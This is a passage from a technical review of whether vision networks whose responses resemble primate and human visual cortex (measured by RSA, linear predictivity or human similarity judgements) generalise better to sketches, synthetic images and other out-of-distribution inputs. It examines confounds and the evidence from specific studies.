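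A more philosophical reply concerns what it means to represent something. Most neuroscientists and psychologists implicitly take an externalist view, on which a response represents a dog because of how it relates to dogs in the world. On a holistic view, it represents a dog because of how it relates to the system's other responses, much as some linguists explain a word's meaning by the words that accompany it. On the holistic view, any two systems with the same pattern of distances between responses, including the patch network, would by definition represent the world in the same way.

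Fodor and Lepore, whose dispute with Churchland led to methods like RSA, objected that this holistic view offers no principled way to decide how much weight each part of a concept should have. If one person's concept of a dog includes its loyalty and another's does not, how similar the two concepts are depends on the weight given to loyalty. Dujmović and colleagues add that the view makes similarity depend on which images a researcher happens to choose, so the patch network would share its representation with IT on one set of images but not on another.

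The dispute over what "representation" means matters little for predicting generalisation. A holist can say that the patch network represented the patched images as IT represents the originals, but must still explain why the network failed when the patch was removed.

### Why a score leaves the mechanism open

Even without confounds, RSA would leave the mechanism undetermined, because researchers have to choose a distance measure, and each measure is sensitive to different properties of the responses. For example, a network could match cortex on correlation distance, which ignores the overall strength of a response, but not on Euclidean distance.

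We would need to know which of these properties the brain uses for recognition before claiming that the network recognises objects as the brain does. The score can't show this, because someone had to choose a distance measure before computing it. A good match supports, at most, the weaker claim that the brain could work this way. Even that claim is hard to use if networks can solve the task in many different ways, because the match then rules out few explanations of what the brain does.

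Someone who only wants to predict OOD accuracy could ignore the mechanism if the correlation is reliable. But expecting a correlation found on one kind of image to hold on another assumes that the networks and cortex have something in common that persists when the images change. If nobody knows what they share, it is hard to say on which new images the correlation should hold.

A low score can be misleading too. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four model neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. The preferred directions are evenly spaced, but the whole set can start at any angle φ. For four test directions at right angles, the inner product between neighbouring ones is

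sin φ · cos φ

If φ is zero, each test direction activates a single neuron, and all the response patterns are √2 apart. If φ is 45 degrees, each test direction activates two neurons. The patterns for neighbouring directions share one active neuron and are 1 apart, while those for opposite directions remain √2 apart. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases, but the RDMs differ. The RSA correlation between them is undefined because all the distances in the first are the same.

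Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such codes perform equally well on any task that treats all directions alike, if the readout turns with the code. They also found the effect in networks trained to encode images. The two codes here have the same design and differ only in where they start, whereas the elephant-shaped responses of Braun and colleagues required a much freer rearrangement of the units. The equivalence no longer holds if some directions matter more than others, as when a task depends on whether an object is upright.

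### Controversial stimuli and other remedies

The usual statistical precautions do little against an unknown confound. Cross-validation tests a fit on held-out images, but these contain the confound too. Confound regression subtracts the effect of a nuisance feature, but researchers have to identify the feature first. Subtracting the similarity of the raw pixels, as Cui and colleagues do, would hardly reduce the effect of a patch that covers so little of the image. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can completely remove confounds from comparisons of complex networks on natural photographs.

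Dujmović and colleagues therefore recommend changing the images. The simplest step is to compute scores on more varied datasets, since two features that occur together in one dataset may occur separately in another. For example, *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 networks with human fMRI responses to natural and artificial images. Dujmović and colleagues cite its results as a published case in which the match depends on the images.

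The team also recommends using several measures, such as RSA, linear predictivity and CKA. This helps when a confound affects the measures differently, as the patch might, but not when all the measures agree, as they do for the invented shape and texture encoders. Ramirez (2026), in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, argues more broadly that vision scientists shouldn't treat agreement across methods and species as a principle of inference.

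A controlled experiment is more informative because it changes one feature and holds the others fixed, as the background swap did. Researchers can also start from a hypothesis, such as that image brightness drives the responses, and work out the RDM it implies. Dujmović and colleagues consider this a good use of RSA because the target then represents a clearly stated hypothesis rather than a complex system whose features are unknown.

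Golan and colleagues designed controversial stimuli, images for which different models make conflicting predictions. In the dot example, one could move the dot in the dog image from 0 to 12, the car's position. For the system that reads the dots, the new image is at distance 0 from the car and 12 from the original dog. For a system that uses the animal's shape, it is still very close to the original dog. Recording IT's response to this image would show which system is the better model, even though both scored highly on the original four images.

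This method requires candidate models that disagree, so it can't reveal a confound that they all rely on. It also requires new recordings, because existing ones rarely include the images on which two particular networks differ most. Until such recordings exist, Dujmović and colleagues ask researchers to describe a high RSA score as similarity of representational geometries and to state which differences between the systems remain possible.

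## Whether networks more similar to cortex generalise better

The patch experiments show that a network can match IT and still fail on new images, but nobody uses patch networks in practice. Among ordinary networks, those with higher cortical-similarity scores may still recognise sketches and silhouettes better. Researchers can test this by measuring both properties in many networks. The most direct test comes from a group at EPFL and MIT, who began with IT itself, because resembling IT would do little to help a network if IT didn't support recognition in new styles.

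### Reading new styles out of macaque IT

People may recognise a sketched dog because IT responds to it much as it does to a photographed one, so the same simple readout works for both. Alternatively, IT's responses may change with the style of the image, and later brain areas may correct for this. I Gusti Bagus, Marques and colleagues tested the first possibility in *Primate Inferotemporal Cortex Neurons Generalize Better to Novel Image Distributions*, a 2022 workshop abstract. They fitted a linear readout to 71 IT sites' responses to one kind of image, then tested it without refitting on twelve other kinds. Each test was a choice between two objects, so guessing gives 50%. The readout was right 73% of the time on the familiar kind and 68% on the others.

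For comparison, the team used just enough units from each network's second-to-last layer to reach the same 73% accuracy on familiar images. Readouts from those units averaged 60% on the new kinds of images. Accuracy therefore fell from 23 points above chance to 18 for IT and to 10 for the networks. Because the two were matched on familiar images, the gap can't simply mean that IT is better at recognising objects in general.

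I Gusti Bagus and colleagues extended the experiment in a short 2024 conference paper, presented as a poster. No full-length version seems to have followed. They recorded from two macaques and fitted the readout to responses to HvM images, which show rendered objects on random backgrounds. Four of the twelve new styles were made from HvM images: silhouettes, outlines, skeletons and convex hulls (the shape of a rubber band stretched around the object). The others were line drawings, cartoons, mosaics, sketches, paintings, colour and grey photographs, and renderings from a different graphics program. The monkeys had no training on these styles in the laboratory, though nobody knows what they had seen before.

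A small sample of sites can't match the accuracy of a whole brain, so the team measured how accuracy grew with the number of sites and training images, then extrapolated using a logarithmic curve. On the new styles, the extended curve reaches human accuracy at about 800 sites and 1,000 training images, which agrees with earlier estimates for familiar images.

That figure is much less certain than the 68%. If the 2024 recordings were about as large as those from 2022, the curve extends roughly eleven times beyond the data. The team checked the curve against separate recordings, but only for HvM images. They also left out styles without human data and styles for which the curve overestimated the measured accuracy. IT may need far more sites to handle those styles, or may support them less well.

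Even so, the measured accuracy is good evidence that IT carries information that survives a change of style. A simple argument suggests that a network could inherit it. Suppose a weighted sum of the network's units φ(x) predicted the IT responses r(x) exactly for every image, so that r(x) = Wφ(x). An IT readout with weights v would then give

v·r(x) = v·Wφ(x) = (Wᵀv)·φ(x)

The right-hand side is a linear readout of the network, and it gives the same answers as the IT readout, on sketches as well as photographs. But linear predictivity measures the fit only on the images in the benchmark, and the fit is far from exact. The argument is a reason to expect a trend across networks, but we can't use it to predict how strong the trend will be.

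### The trend across 155 networks

I Gusti Bagus and colleagues compared linear predictivity for IT with accuracy on the twelve new styles across 155 networks from Brain-Score. They measured accuracy using a ridge readout fitted to each network's own responses to HvM images. The correlation was 0.46.

Squaring 0.46 gives 0.21, so IT similarity accounts for about 21% of the variance in OOD accuracy. Someone choosing between two networks may find another calculation more useful. If the scores are jointly normal, which roughly means bell-shaped distributions and a straight-line relationship with even scatter, then

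P(the more IT-like of two networks generalises better) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With a correlation of 0.46, the more cortex-like of two networks would generalise better 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reaching 80% would require a correlation of 0.81.

The differences in accuracy are also small. The team fitted the curve

OOD accuracy = 0.51 × e^(0.26s)

where s is the IT score. A score of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 52%, and a score of 0.6 gives 60%. The plotted scores run roughly between these two values, so moving from one end of the range to the other adds about seven points on a test where guessing gives 50%.

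This is also an unusual test of generalisation, because it doesn't use the classifier that the network learned in training. The twelve styles are new to the readout, but not necessarily to the network. Training images from the web probably include many cartoons, and a network trained on ImageNet is probably better suited to ordinary photographs than to the rendered objects used to train the readout. The result therefore shows how well one fixed readout transfers between styles. The accuracy of a network's own labels for sketches might follow a different trend.

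### Other ways to get the same correlation

Linear predictivity and RSA can rank networks differently, so the correlation of 0.46 may not hold for RSA scores. Höfling and colleagues found that linear predictivity scores were nearly saturated among the best networks, while RSA scores were not. RSA might therefore predict OOD accuracy better or worse than linear predictivity does, and only a separate test could show which.

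The two scores may also share images. Brain-Score's IT recordings include responses to HvM images, the readout was trained on HvM images, and a third of the test styles derive from them. A network that separates these objects well could therefore score higher on both measures without generalising better to new styles overall. A cleaner test would measure similarity and generalisation on different sets of objects.

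Another problem is that many of the networks are not independent, because public collections contain many versions of the same few designs, trained on the same photographs. If all 155 networks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from 0.33 to 0.58. If they carried only as much information as 40 independent networks, it would run from 0.17 to 0.67. Even networks of different designs may not be independent. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* reports that the networks that best match human fMRI responses also tend to resemble each other.

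### Ordinary accuracy as a common cause

The most serious alternative explanation is that generally better networks score higher on every measure. This could produce the correlation only if ordinary accuracy correlates with both OOD accuracy and similarity to cortex.

The link with OOD accuracy is strong, both in the ImageNetV2 comparison by Taori and colleagues and in the circuit experiment on PACS.

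The link with cortical similarity is less clear. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes reports that Brain-Score rises with ImageNet accuracy and then levels off among the most accurate networks. In a talk abstract from the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* session, Linsley and colleagues write that recent networks with human-level accuracy predict IT responses no better than networks from a decade ago.

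The link looks more consistent with human fMRI. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* used ridge regression to predict responses to natural photographs and found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy matched visual cortex better. The "generalization" in its title refers to ImageNet accuracy, so the paper provides no evidence about sketches.

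It does suggest a possible common cause, local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions a network's responses vary in among images that the network treats as close neighbours. Networks with a lower value matched cortex better and were more accurate. Larger networks and larger training sets tended to lower the value, so differences in training data could explain part of the trend.

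Researchers can allow for ordinary accuracy with a partial correlation. If x is similarity to cortex, y is OOD accuracy and z is ordinary accuracy, the correlation between x and y with z held fixed is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

I Gusti Bagus and colleagues report neither r_xz nor r_yz, so the values below are hypothetical. Only the 0.46 comes from their paper.

| Similarity and ordinary accuracy (r_xz) | OOD and ordinary accuracy (r_yz) | Similarity and OOD accuracy (r_xy) | Partial correlation |
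|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

In the middle row, almost none of the correlation remains. The more IT-like of two networks with the same ordinary accuracy would generalise better only about 52% of the time. In the top row, most of the correlation remains. The two rows differ only in how strongly similarity correlates with ordinary accuracy, and the evidence on that link is mixed.

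A small partial correlation would mean that the similarity score is of little practical use as a predictor, because ordinary accuracy is much easier to measure than similarity to cortex. IT-like features could still be useful, however. They might improve a network's accuracy on both photographs and sketches, in which case holding ordinary accuracy fixed would remove part of a real benefit.

### When effective robustness replaces raw accuracy

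Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, compared 70 networks' representational similarity to human fMRI responses in V1, V2, V4 and IT with their effective robustness on several sets of OOD images. They used effective robustness instead of raw OOD accuracy to control for ordinary accuracy. The networks were all trained on ImageNet, so large differences in training data couldn't explain the result either.

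In V1 and V2, networks that better matched people's fMRI responses were also more robust to changes in texture, whether those responses were to natural or synthetic images. In V4 and IT, this correlation appeared only for responses to synthetic images.

This is a problem for using ordinary IT scores, because researchers usually compute them from natural photographs. One possible explanation is that synthetic images, unlike most natural photographs, separate shape from texture, as in the example of the two encoders. This would also make the positive result from macaques less surprising, because HvM images have random backgrounds and so are artificial too. However, the two studies differ in species, recording method and similarity measure, and any of these could be responsible.

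Choksi and colleagues give no correlation values in their conference abstract. With four areas, two kinds of scanner image and several sets of OOD images, there are many possible correlations, and some would look convincing by chance. They do not mention correcting for this. The pattern in the early areas is more persuasive because it appeared with both kinds of scanner image.

*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* also suggests that features like those in early visual areas help generalisation. Its model of the ventral stream has a separate stage for each area, and the researchers trained a classifier on each stage. The classifier on the V2-like stage had the highest OOD accuracy and agreed best with people. This result can support the idea that V2-like features help, but it can't establish a trend across networks, because it comes from a single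 family of models that were designed to resemble cortex and weren't ranked by a similarity score.

### Adversarial robustness

Another large comparison, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, tested adversarial robustness instead of OOD accuracy. The team compared 144 networks on 105 Brain-Score benchmarks and then attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four methods. The attacks could change each pixel by at most a quarter, a half or one step on a 255-step brightness scale. The team set lower limits than usual so that the networks' accuracies would stay spread out instead of all dropping to zero.

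The table shows how much of the variance in accuracy under attack each average score explained. The behavioural benchmarks compare networks' choices with people's. The engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on ordinary, degraded and OOD images.

| Average score | Weakest attack | Middle attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
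| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The neural average never explained more than 9.4% of the variance in accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy under the strongest attack was not significant. Under the two weaker attacks, the engineering tests predicted accuracy better than all the comparisons with the brain did.

Hoak and colleagues suspected that averaging hid the useful benchmarks, and they describe some individual ones as strong predictors. This seems too generous, because the scale of their plot runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 would account for only 16% of the variance. Correlations that large are unlikely to arise by chance, since the largest of 105 correlations between unrelated measures across 144 independent networks would typically be about 0.23. But the networks are not independent, and several were adversarially trained, which could affect both their robustness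 and their match to cortex.

Among the neural benchmarks, those for V4 and IT had the strongest correlations with robustness to the weaker attacks. Under the strongest attack, the strongest correlation was with a measure of how well a network predicts V2 responses to textures. Benchmarks based on fMRI mostly had the most negative correlations. This might be because the recordings differ, or because the formulas for measuring similarity do. The fMRI benchmarks mainly compare RDMs, whereas those that predict macaque responses in V4 and IT use regression. The choice between RSA and linear predictivity could therefore even change the sign of a correlation.

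The selection of networks may matter too. The team left out seven whose first stage simulates V1, because the attacks could not follow these networks' gradients properly. They suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the robustness of such networks for the same reason. The exclusion was sensible, but it removed some of the networks built specifically to resemble early visual cortex.

The workshop proceedings containing these results appeared in January 2026. In the first version, from early 2025, Hoak and colleagues tested 118 networks, and the neural average explained up to 13% of the variance. The neural benchmarks' correlations with robustness were mostly positive and fairly stable as the attacks grew stronger, whereas in the later version they were at both extremes. The two versions also used different correlation formulas for individual benchmarks, so the added networks may not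 fully explain the change. Still, a conclusion that changes this much between versions is not a good basis for choosing a network.

### Similarity to human judgements

Researchers can also compare networks with people's judgements of images, which avoids the noise and expense of brain recordings. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed conference paper, used a task in which people saw three images and picked the odd one out. For a network, the two images that produce the most similar responses count as a pair, and the third is its choice. People don't always agree, so even a perfect model could match only about 67% of their choices.

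Across networks, the match to human choices correlated only weakly with ImageNet accuracy (0.099). Networks with different architectures matched people about equally well, but the training data and objective made a clear difference.

Ordinary accuracy can hardly be a common cause here, but this also limits how well such a score can predict OOD accuracy. Three correlations among the same networks have to be compatible with each other, and the partial correlation can't exceed 1, so

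r_xy ≤ r_xz r_yz + √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If ordinary and OOD accuracy correlated at, say, 0.95 in the same networks, the match to human choices could correlate with OOD accuracy at no more than about 0.41. The match could still explain much of the small amount of variation in OOD accuracy that ordinary accuracy doesn't explain.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 networks with people in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, also a peer-reviewed conference paper. They correlated more than 425,000 judgements of how similar pairs of images are, made by about 1,200 people, with the similarities in each network. This is RSA with human judgements in place of brain recordings. They then looked up each network's accuracy on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches.

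| | Five most human-like networks | Five closest to average | Five least human-like networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The most human-like networks did best, but the least human-like ones came second. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted a U-shape like this for few-shot learning, in which a network learns a new category from a handful of examples. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions of the form "is it closer to A or to B?", and a student interprets the answers using its own sense of similarity. If the two disagree on a share ε of such questions, each answer is worth

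1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits

An answer provides 0.53 bits of information if they disagree on 10% of the questions. It provides the same amount if they disagree on 90%, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can reverse them back. If they disagree on 50%, the answers provide no information.

The theory fits the data less well than the matching shapes suggest. It puts the low point at 50% disagreement, where the student's judgements are unrelated to the teacher's, but the low point in the data is near the average network, which need not be at 50%. A simpler explanation is that one strong family of networks happens to be at the low end of the similarity range. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that all the BEiT networks, a family of transformers, had very low similarity to people but learned well from few examples. With only five networks in each group, a single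 family could easily account for the high accuracy on the right of the table.

The table also makes no allowance for ordinary accuracy. For that, Sucholutsky and Griffiths computed partial correlations across all 491 networks. To capture the U-shape, they used the squared distance from average similarity:

z² = ((similarity − mean) / standard deviation)²

With ImageNet accuracy held fixed, z² had a correlation of 0.17 with accuracy on ImageNet-R and 0.19 with accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. z² measures how unusual a network's similarity to cortex is, whether high or low. The correlations are highly significant because there are so many networks, but they account for only 3% to 4% of the variance. According to the paper, squaring made the correlations slightly stronger, so plain similarity would have slightly weaker ones.

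Holding ImageNet accuracy fixed may not remove every common cause either. Some of the networks were first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, which seemed to raise both their similarity to people and their few-shot performance.

Later work has mostly used human judgements to change networks rather than rank them. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes two such methods, gLocal and DreamSim. gLocal adjusts a network's overall arrangement of images to fit human judgements but preserves which images are close neighbours. Performance on other tasks stays the same or improves slightly. DreamSim improved performance at counting, retrieving images and dividing images into regions. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) tested few-shot learning and OOD detection, which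 means noticing that an image is unfamiliar, after a similar adjustment. A network could do well at OOD detection without being able to label the image.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also tested how well similarity predicts performance on different kinds of images. They measured similarity on photographs of everyday things, and it explained about 20% of the variance in how well models learned from a single example on CIFAR-100, which also contains photographs of objects. The relationship was weaker for small grey images of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits. They conclude that similarity predicts best when the images used to measure it resemble those in the later test. Similarity measured on photographs is therefore likely to predict performance on sketches less well than performance on other photographs.

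## Whether the match to cortex itself survives on new images

A network's match to IT on photographs is a good reason to expect cortex-like behaviour on sketches only if the match also holds on unusual images. Researchers test this by fitting the weights or computing the RDMs on one kind of image, then checking whether the match holds on another.

### Feature failure and mapping failure

Linear predictivity may fall on new images because of the network's features or because of the fitted weights. In a feature failure, no single weighted sum of the network's units predicts the responses to both the images used for fitting and the new ones. In a mapping failure, such a weighted sum exists, but the images used for fitting weren't varied enough to identify it.

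Suppose a site in IT responds only to shape, with +1 for a dog's shape and −1 for a car's. One network has a shape unit and a texture unit, which each give +1 for dog and −1 for car. Another network has only the texture unit. Shape and texture always agree in the photographs and always disagree in a set of mixed images. Ridge regression with a very small penalty then gives these weights:

| Images used for fitting | Network with both units | Network with texture only |
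|---|---|---|
| Photographs | shape ½, texture ½ | texture 1 |
| Mixed images | shape ½, texture −½ | texture −1 |
| Equal numbers of both | shape 1, texture 0 | texture 0 |

With regression weights fitted to photographs, both networks perfectly predict the site's responses to other photographs. For an image with a dog's shape and a car's texture, the site's response is +1, but the first network predicts 0 and the second predicts −1. The first network has the shape feature it needs, but the photographs gave no basis for weighting shape above texture in the regression.

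Refitting on the mixed images alone can't distinguish the two kinds of failure, because both networks then predict those images perfectly but fail on photographs. Only a fit to mixed images and photographs together can, because it succeeds for the first network and fails for the second.

A mapping failure is mainly a problem with the recordings, and recording responses to more varied images could fix it. A feature failure gives more reason to doubt that the network will generalise as cortex does, because the network lacks something that cortex has. RSA on unfitted features avoids mapping failures because it has no weights to fit.

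### Held-out colours and contrasts in IT

In an early report, *DNN-based encoding models for the visual cortex fail to generalize*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to predict macaque IT responses to about 11,000 images. For hue, contrast and intensity, they fitted the weights on the 85% of images with the lowest values and tested them on the rest. For categories, they held out a random subset. The table shows how much of its ordinary explained variance the network kept on the held-out images.

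| Held-out images | Share of ordinary score kept |
|---|---|
| New object categories | 0.84 |
| Highest hue values | 0.46 |
| Highest contrast | 0.44 |
| Highest intensity | 0.20 |

Predictions therefore carried over fairly well to new kinds of object but poorly to images that differed in simple visual properties.

The full paper, *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024), uses 8,233 natural images that seven monkeys viewed over 109 sessions. Most of the 640 electrodes were in IT, with some in V2 and V4. The team tested eight networks and added saturation and colour temperature to the image properties. For every property, every network did worse when the team held out the quarter of images with the highest values. The share of performance kept ranged from 0.66, for CLIP on colour temperature, to 0.20, for a vision transformer on saturation.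 The team did not test held-out categories, so the higher figure of 0.84 for those comes from a single network in the early report.

Much of this loss is probably mapping failure. The ordinary score is measured on a random quarter of the images, which covers the whole range of each property. A single set of weights achieves that score, so the features can support predictions across the range when the fit includes examples from all of it. Madan and colleagues also note that the networks had plausibly been trained on images like these, so the images may have been new only to the regression.

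Restriction of range may explain some of the loss. Images from the top quarter of a property vary less in that property, which can lower the correlation between predictions and responses even with perfectly good weights. If that correlation were 0.7 overall and the predictions were half as spread out in the held-out images, the explained variance would fall to 40% of its usual value. The real effect is probably smaller, because IT responds strongly to object identity, which still varies among those images.

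Madan and colleagues tried to explain the losses by how far the test images were from the images used for fitting:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ [1 − cos(tᵢ, sₖ)]

Here tᵢ is a pretrained ResNet-18's response to test image i, sₖ is its response to fitting image k, and n is the number of test images. D is the average distance from each test image to its closest fitting image. Across all the splits by image property, D had a rank correlation of −0.45 with linear predictivity. In a separate test that split the images by distance directly, the correlation was −0.49. The team calls D a strong predictor, but it accounts for only 20% to 24% of the variance in ranks. The early report labels a value of −0.76 as R², but this must be an ordinary correlation because R² in this sense can't be negative.

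The more important result for someone choosing a network is that the ranking of the networks changed drastically from one shift to another, as Madan and colleagues report in the abstract of the published version. The network that best predicts IT on ordinary photographs may therefore not be the best on very bright or highly saturated ones.

### Synthetic patterns in V4

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, tested a larger change than hue or contrast, using recordings from area V4 in three macaques. The familiar set had 640 greyscale images of rendered objects on random backgrounds, in the same eight categories as HvM. The unfamiliar set contained abstract patterns with no recognisable objects. A program had designed them to activate particular V4 sites strongly, in some cases while keeping other sites quiet.

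For each of 38 networks, the team fitted weighted sums of the network's units to the recorded responses to object images. The networks' median correlations with the recordings ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on new object images, but from 0.35 to 0.61 on the synthetic patterns. With ResNet-50, the correlation was above 0.6 at 85% of sites for object images but at only 38% for synthetic patterns.

Ren and Bashivan also fitted ResNet-50 to the synthetic patterns. Its predictions for other synthetic patterns improved, but they hardly transferred to object images. Both networks in the shape and texture example also fail to transfer, so we can't determine from this result whether the features or the weights caused the failure. The result does show that a good fit within each kind of image doesn't guarantee a mapping that works for both.

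Another result suggests that object images can hide differences between features. For many V4 sites, ResNet-50's first layer predicted responses to object images almost as well as its best layer, but later layers often predicted responses to the synthetic patterns much better than the first. A researcher with only the object images could conclude that simple features were enough to predict these sites' responses.

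The match sometimes holds on new kinds of images. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* describes models fitted either to natural images or to one of four kinds of texture generated from them. Whichever kind a model was fitted to, it predicted V1 responses to all five kinds about equally well. The textures keep some of the local statistics of the original images, and V1 neurons respond to small patches, so the textures were probably less new to V1 than they look. How unfamiliar an image is may therefore depend on the cortical area as well as on the network's training set.

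### Does better recognition go with a better match?

Ren and Bashivan asked whether networks that recognise unfamiliar images better also predict V4 responses better, including responses to synthetic patterns. For the 33 networks that had a classifier, they measured accuracy on ImageNet and on four OOD sets: renditions, sketches, corrupted photographs, and natural photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassifies them. None of the five accuracies correlated significantly with linear predictivity for V4, on either object images or synthetic patterns.

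A correlation is the same in both directions, so the result for object images also means that, in this sample, a network's ordinary V4 score did not reliably predict how well it would label sketches. The result for synthetic patterns shows that a network can label unfamiliar images well without responding to unfamiliar patterns as V4 does.

The lack of a significant correlation is weaker evidence against a relationship than it may seem. With 33 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant. If the true value were 0.46, as in the IT comparison by I Gusti Bagus and colleagues, a study of this size would fail to detect it a little more than one time in five. The sample was also unusual, since 12 of the 38 networks were adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Such training often improved the match to V4 but tends to reduce accuracy on many OOD images, which could hide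 a positive trend among the other networks.

Adversarial training was the clearest predictor of a good match on the synthetic patterns, and the five highest-scoring networks had all received it. Across networks, though, accuracy under attack correlated significantly with the match on object images but not on the synthetic patterns. Moderate attacks during training gave a better match than very weak or very strong ones, so making a network as robust as possible would not make it most like V4.

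Deeper and wider networks also tended to do better, but networks with larger training sets did not. Networks trained on ImageNet predicted V4 better than networks with the same architecture trained on 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion Instagram images. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, more training data brought the largest gains in OOD accuracy. More training data can therefore improve recognition of unfamiliar images while making the match to V4 worse.

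Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam used human fMRI data to compare a standard ResNet-50 with versions trained on photographs that had been given the textures of paintings. Earlier work had found that this training makes networks rely more on shape and cope better with noise and distortions. The RSA scores of all the versions were very similar, and in several cases the standard network matched the brain better. A network can therefore generalise better without having a higher similarity score.

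### Artificial objects without fitted weights

The main experiments by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam help separate the two kinds of failure because they used RSA without fitting. They compared 14 networks with human fMRI responses in V1 to V4 and in two higher regions regarded as the human counterpart of IT. The images showed eight categories of real objects, such as cats, cars and chairs, and nine categories of artificial objects. Other versions of the real-object images kept only fine or only coarse detail.

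The share of explainable variance a network captures in each region is its RSA score divided by the lower bound of the noise ceiling, then squared. On real objects, several networks reached the ceiling in early visual areas, including on the filtered images, but none did in the higher regions, where the best network captured about 60% of the explainable variance.

On artificial objects, none of the networks still reached the ceiling in V1 or V2. Five of the 14 networks, including VGG-16, which had been among the best on real objects, captured a significantly smaller share of the variance in at least one of these areas. In the higher regions, all but one network still fell short of the ceiling.

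The fall in V1 and V2 is an example of the modulation effect in real recordings. It can't be due to a failed mapping, because no mapping was fitted. The networks may lack the right features, or they may have them but give too much or too little weight to the ones in which artificial objects mostly differ.

In the higher visual regions, the brain grouped artificial objects by both local details and overall shape, while the networks' later layers relied mainly on local details. Overall shape is often all that remains in a silhouette, so this difference could affect recognition too.

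The experiments were small, with six people viewing the artificial objects. The category-level RDMs contained only 28 distances for the real objects and 36 for the artificial ones. With so few people, the test might not detect that a network fell somewhat short of the ceiling, so "reaching the ceiling" on real objects may overstate the match. The direct comparison between real and artificial objects is more convincing.

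### Differences that photographs hide

A match that weakens on new images can still be useful if it weakens more for some networks than for others, because it can then distinguish networks that match cortex equally well on photographs. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) recorded how the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset responded to 284 additional images, most of them spiral gratings, coloured noise or single words. Models fitted to the original natural scenes predicted these responses less well than responses to new natural scenes, even after allowing for noise. Predictions got worse the further the test images were from the fitting images, as in the macaque results.

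The preprint compares two pairs of networks in detail, the first being AlexNet and a vision transformer. On natural scenes, AlexNet predicted early visual areas better and the transformer predicted higher areas better, by at most 10 percentage points of explainable variance. On the synthetic images, the transformer predicted both early and higher areas better, by up to 25 points. The second pair were both ResNet-50 networks, one trained with labels and the other, called MoCo, trained on unlabelled photographs. The label-trained network predicted higher areas slightly better on natural scenes, but MoCo predicted both early and higher areas better on synthetic images, by up to 10 points.

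Gifford and colleagues took this as evidence that networks trained without labels are more robust models of visual cortex, but one pair of networks is too few to support such a general claim. Ren and Bashivan also found that MoCo predicted V4 responses to synthetic patterns better than a network trained with labels, but the other label-free methods they tested had no such advantage. Together, the two results are good evidence that the advantage comes from something specific to MoCo.

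These images are more informative about early vision than about IT, because gratings and noise activate higher areas weakly. The team recommends the dataset mainly for testing models of lower visual areas. Only four of the 284 images are line drawings. Still, scores from synthetic images may predict generalisation better than scores from photographs, since Choksi and colleagues found that effective robustness was linked to the match to V4 and IT only with synthetic images.

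*Brittle Brain Encoding* (Harel, Paugam and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of tied scores. The researchers predicted the brain activity of people playing *Super Mario Bros.* in a scanner, using a network trained to play the game, an untrained network, or the contents of the game console's memory. All three did similarly well on familiar levels, and none generalised to two new levels. A console's memory doesn't work like a brain, so a good score on familiar levels didn't require brain-like processing.

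Researchers can also design the new images to test a particular network's predictions. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, using a ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of it. The two networks predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well. For each recording site, the researchers altered images so that a network's fitted prediction would rise or fall to chosen levels, then showed the altered images to the same monkey the next day.

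The site's firing closely followed the intended levels when the images came from the adversarially trained network. The team had much weaker control with images from the standard network. The adversarially trained network's images strengthened coherent outlines, such as face-like curves, while the standard network's images mostly changed textures, such as fur. The two networks had therefore been predicting IT from quite different properties of the images, even though they had the same ordinary score.

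The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, and the comparison involves only two networks. The test may also favour the adversarially trained network, because changing pixels to raise a network's prediction is close to an adversarial attack, and a standard network is easily affected by changes that a neuron would hardly respond to. That is a real difference between the standard network and IT, but it mainly concerns images designed to exploit the network. Adversarial training has mixed effects on OOD accuracy, so better control of IT neurons is not enough reason to expect better recognition of sketches.

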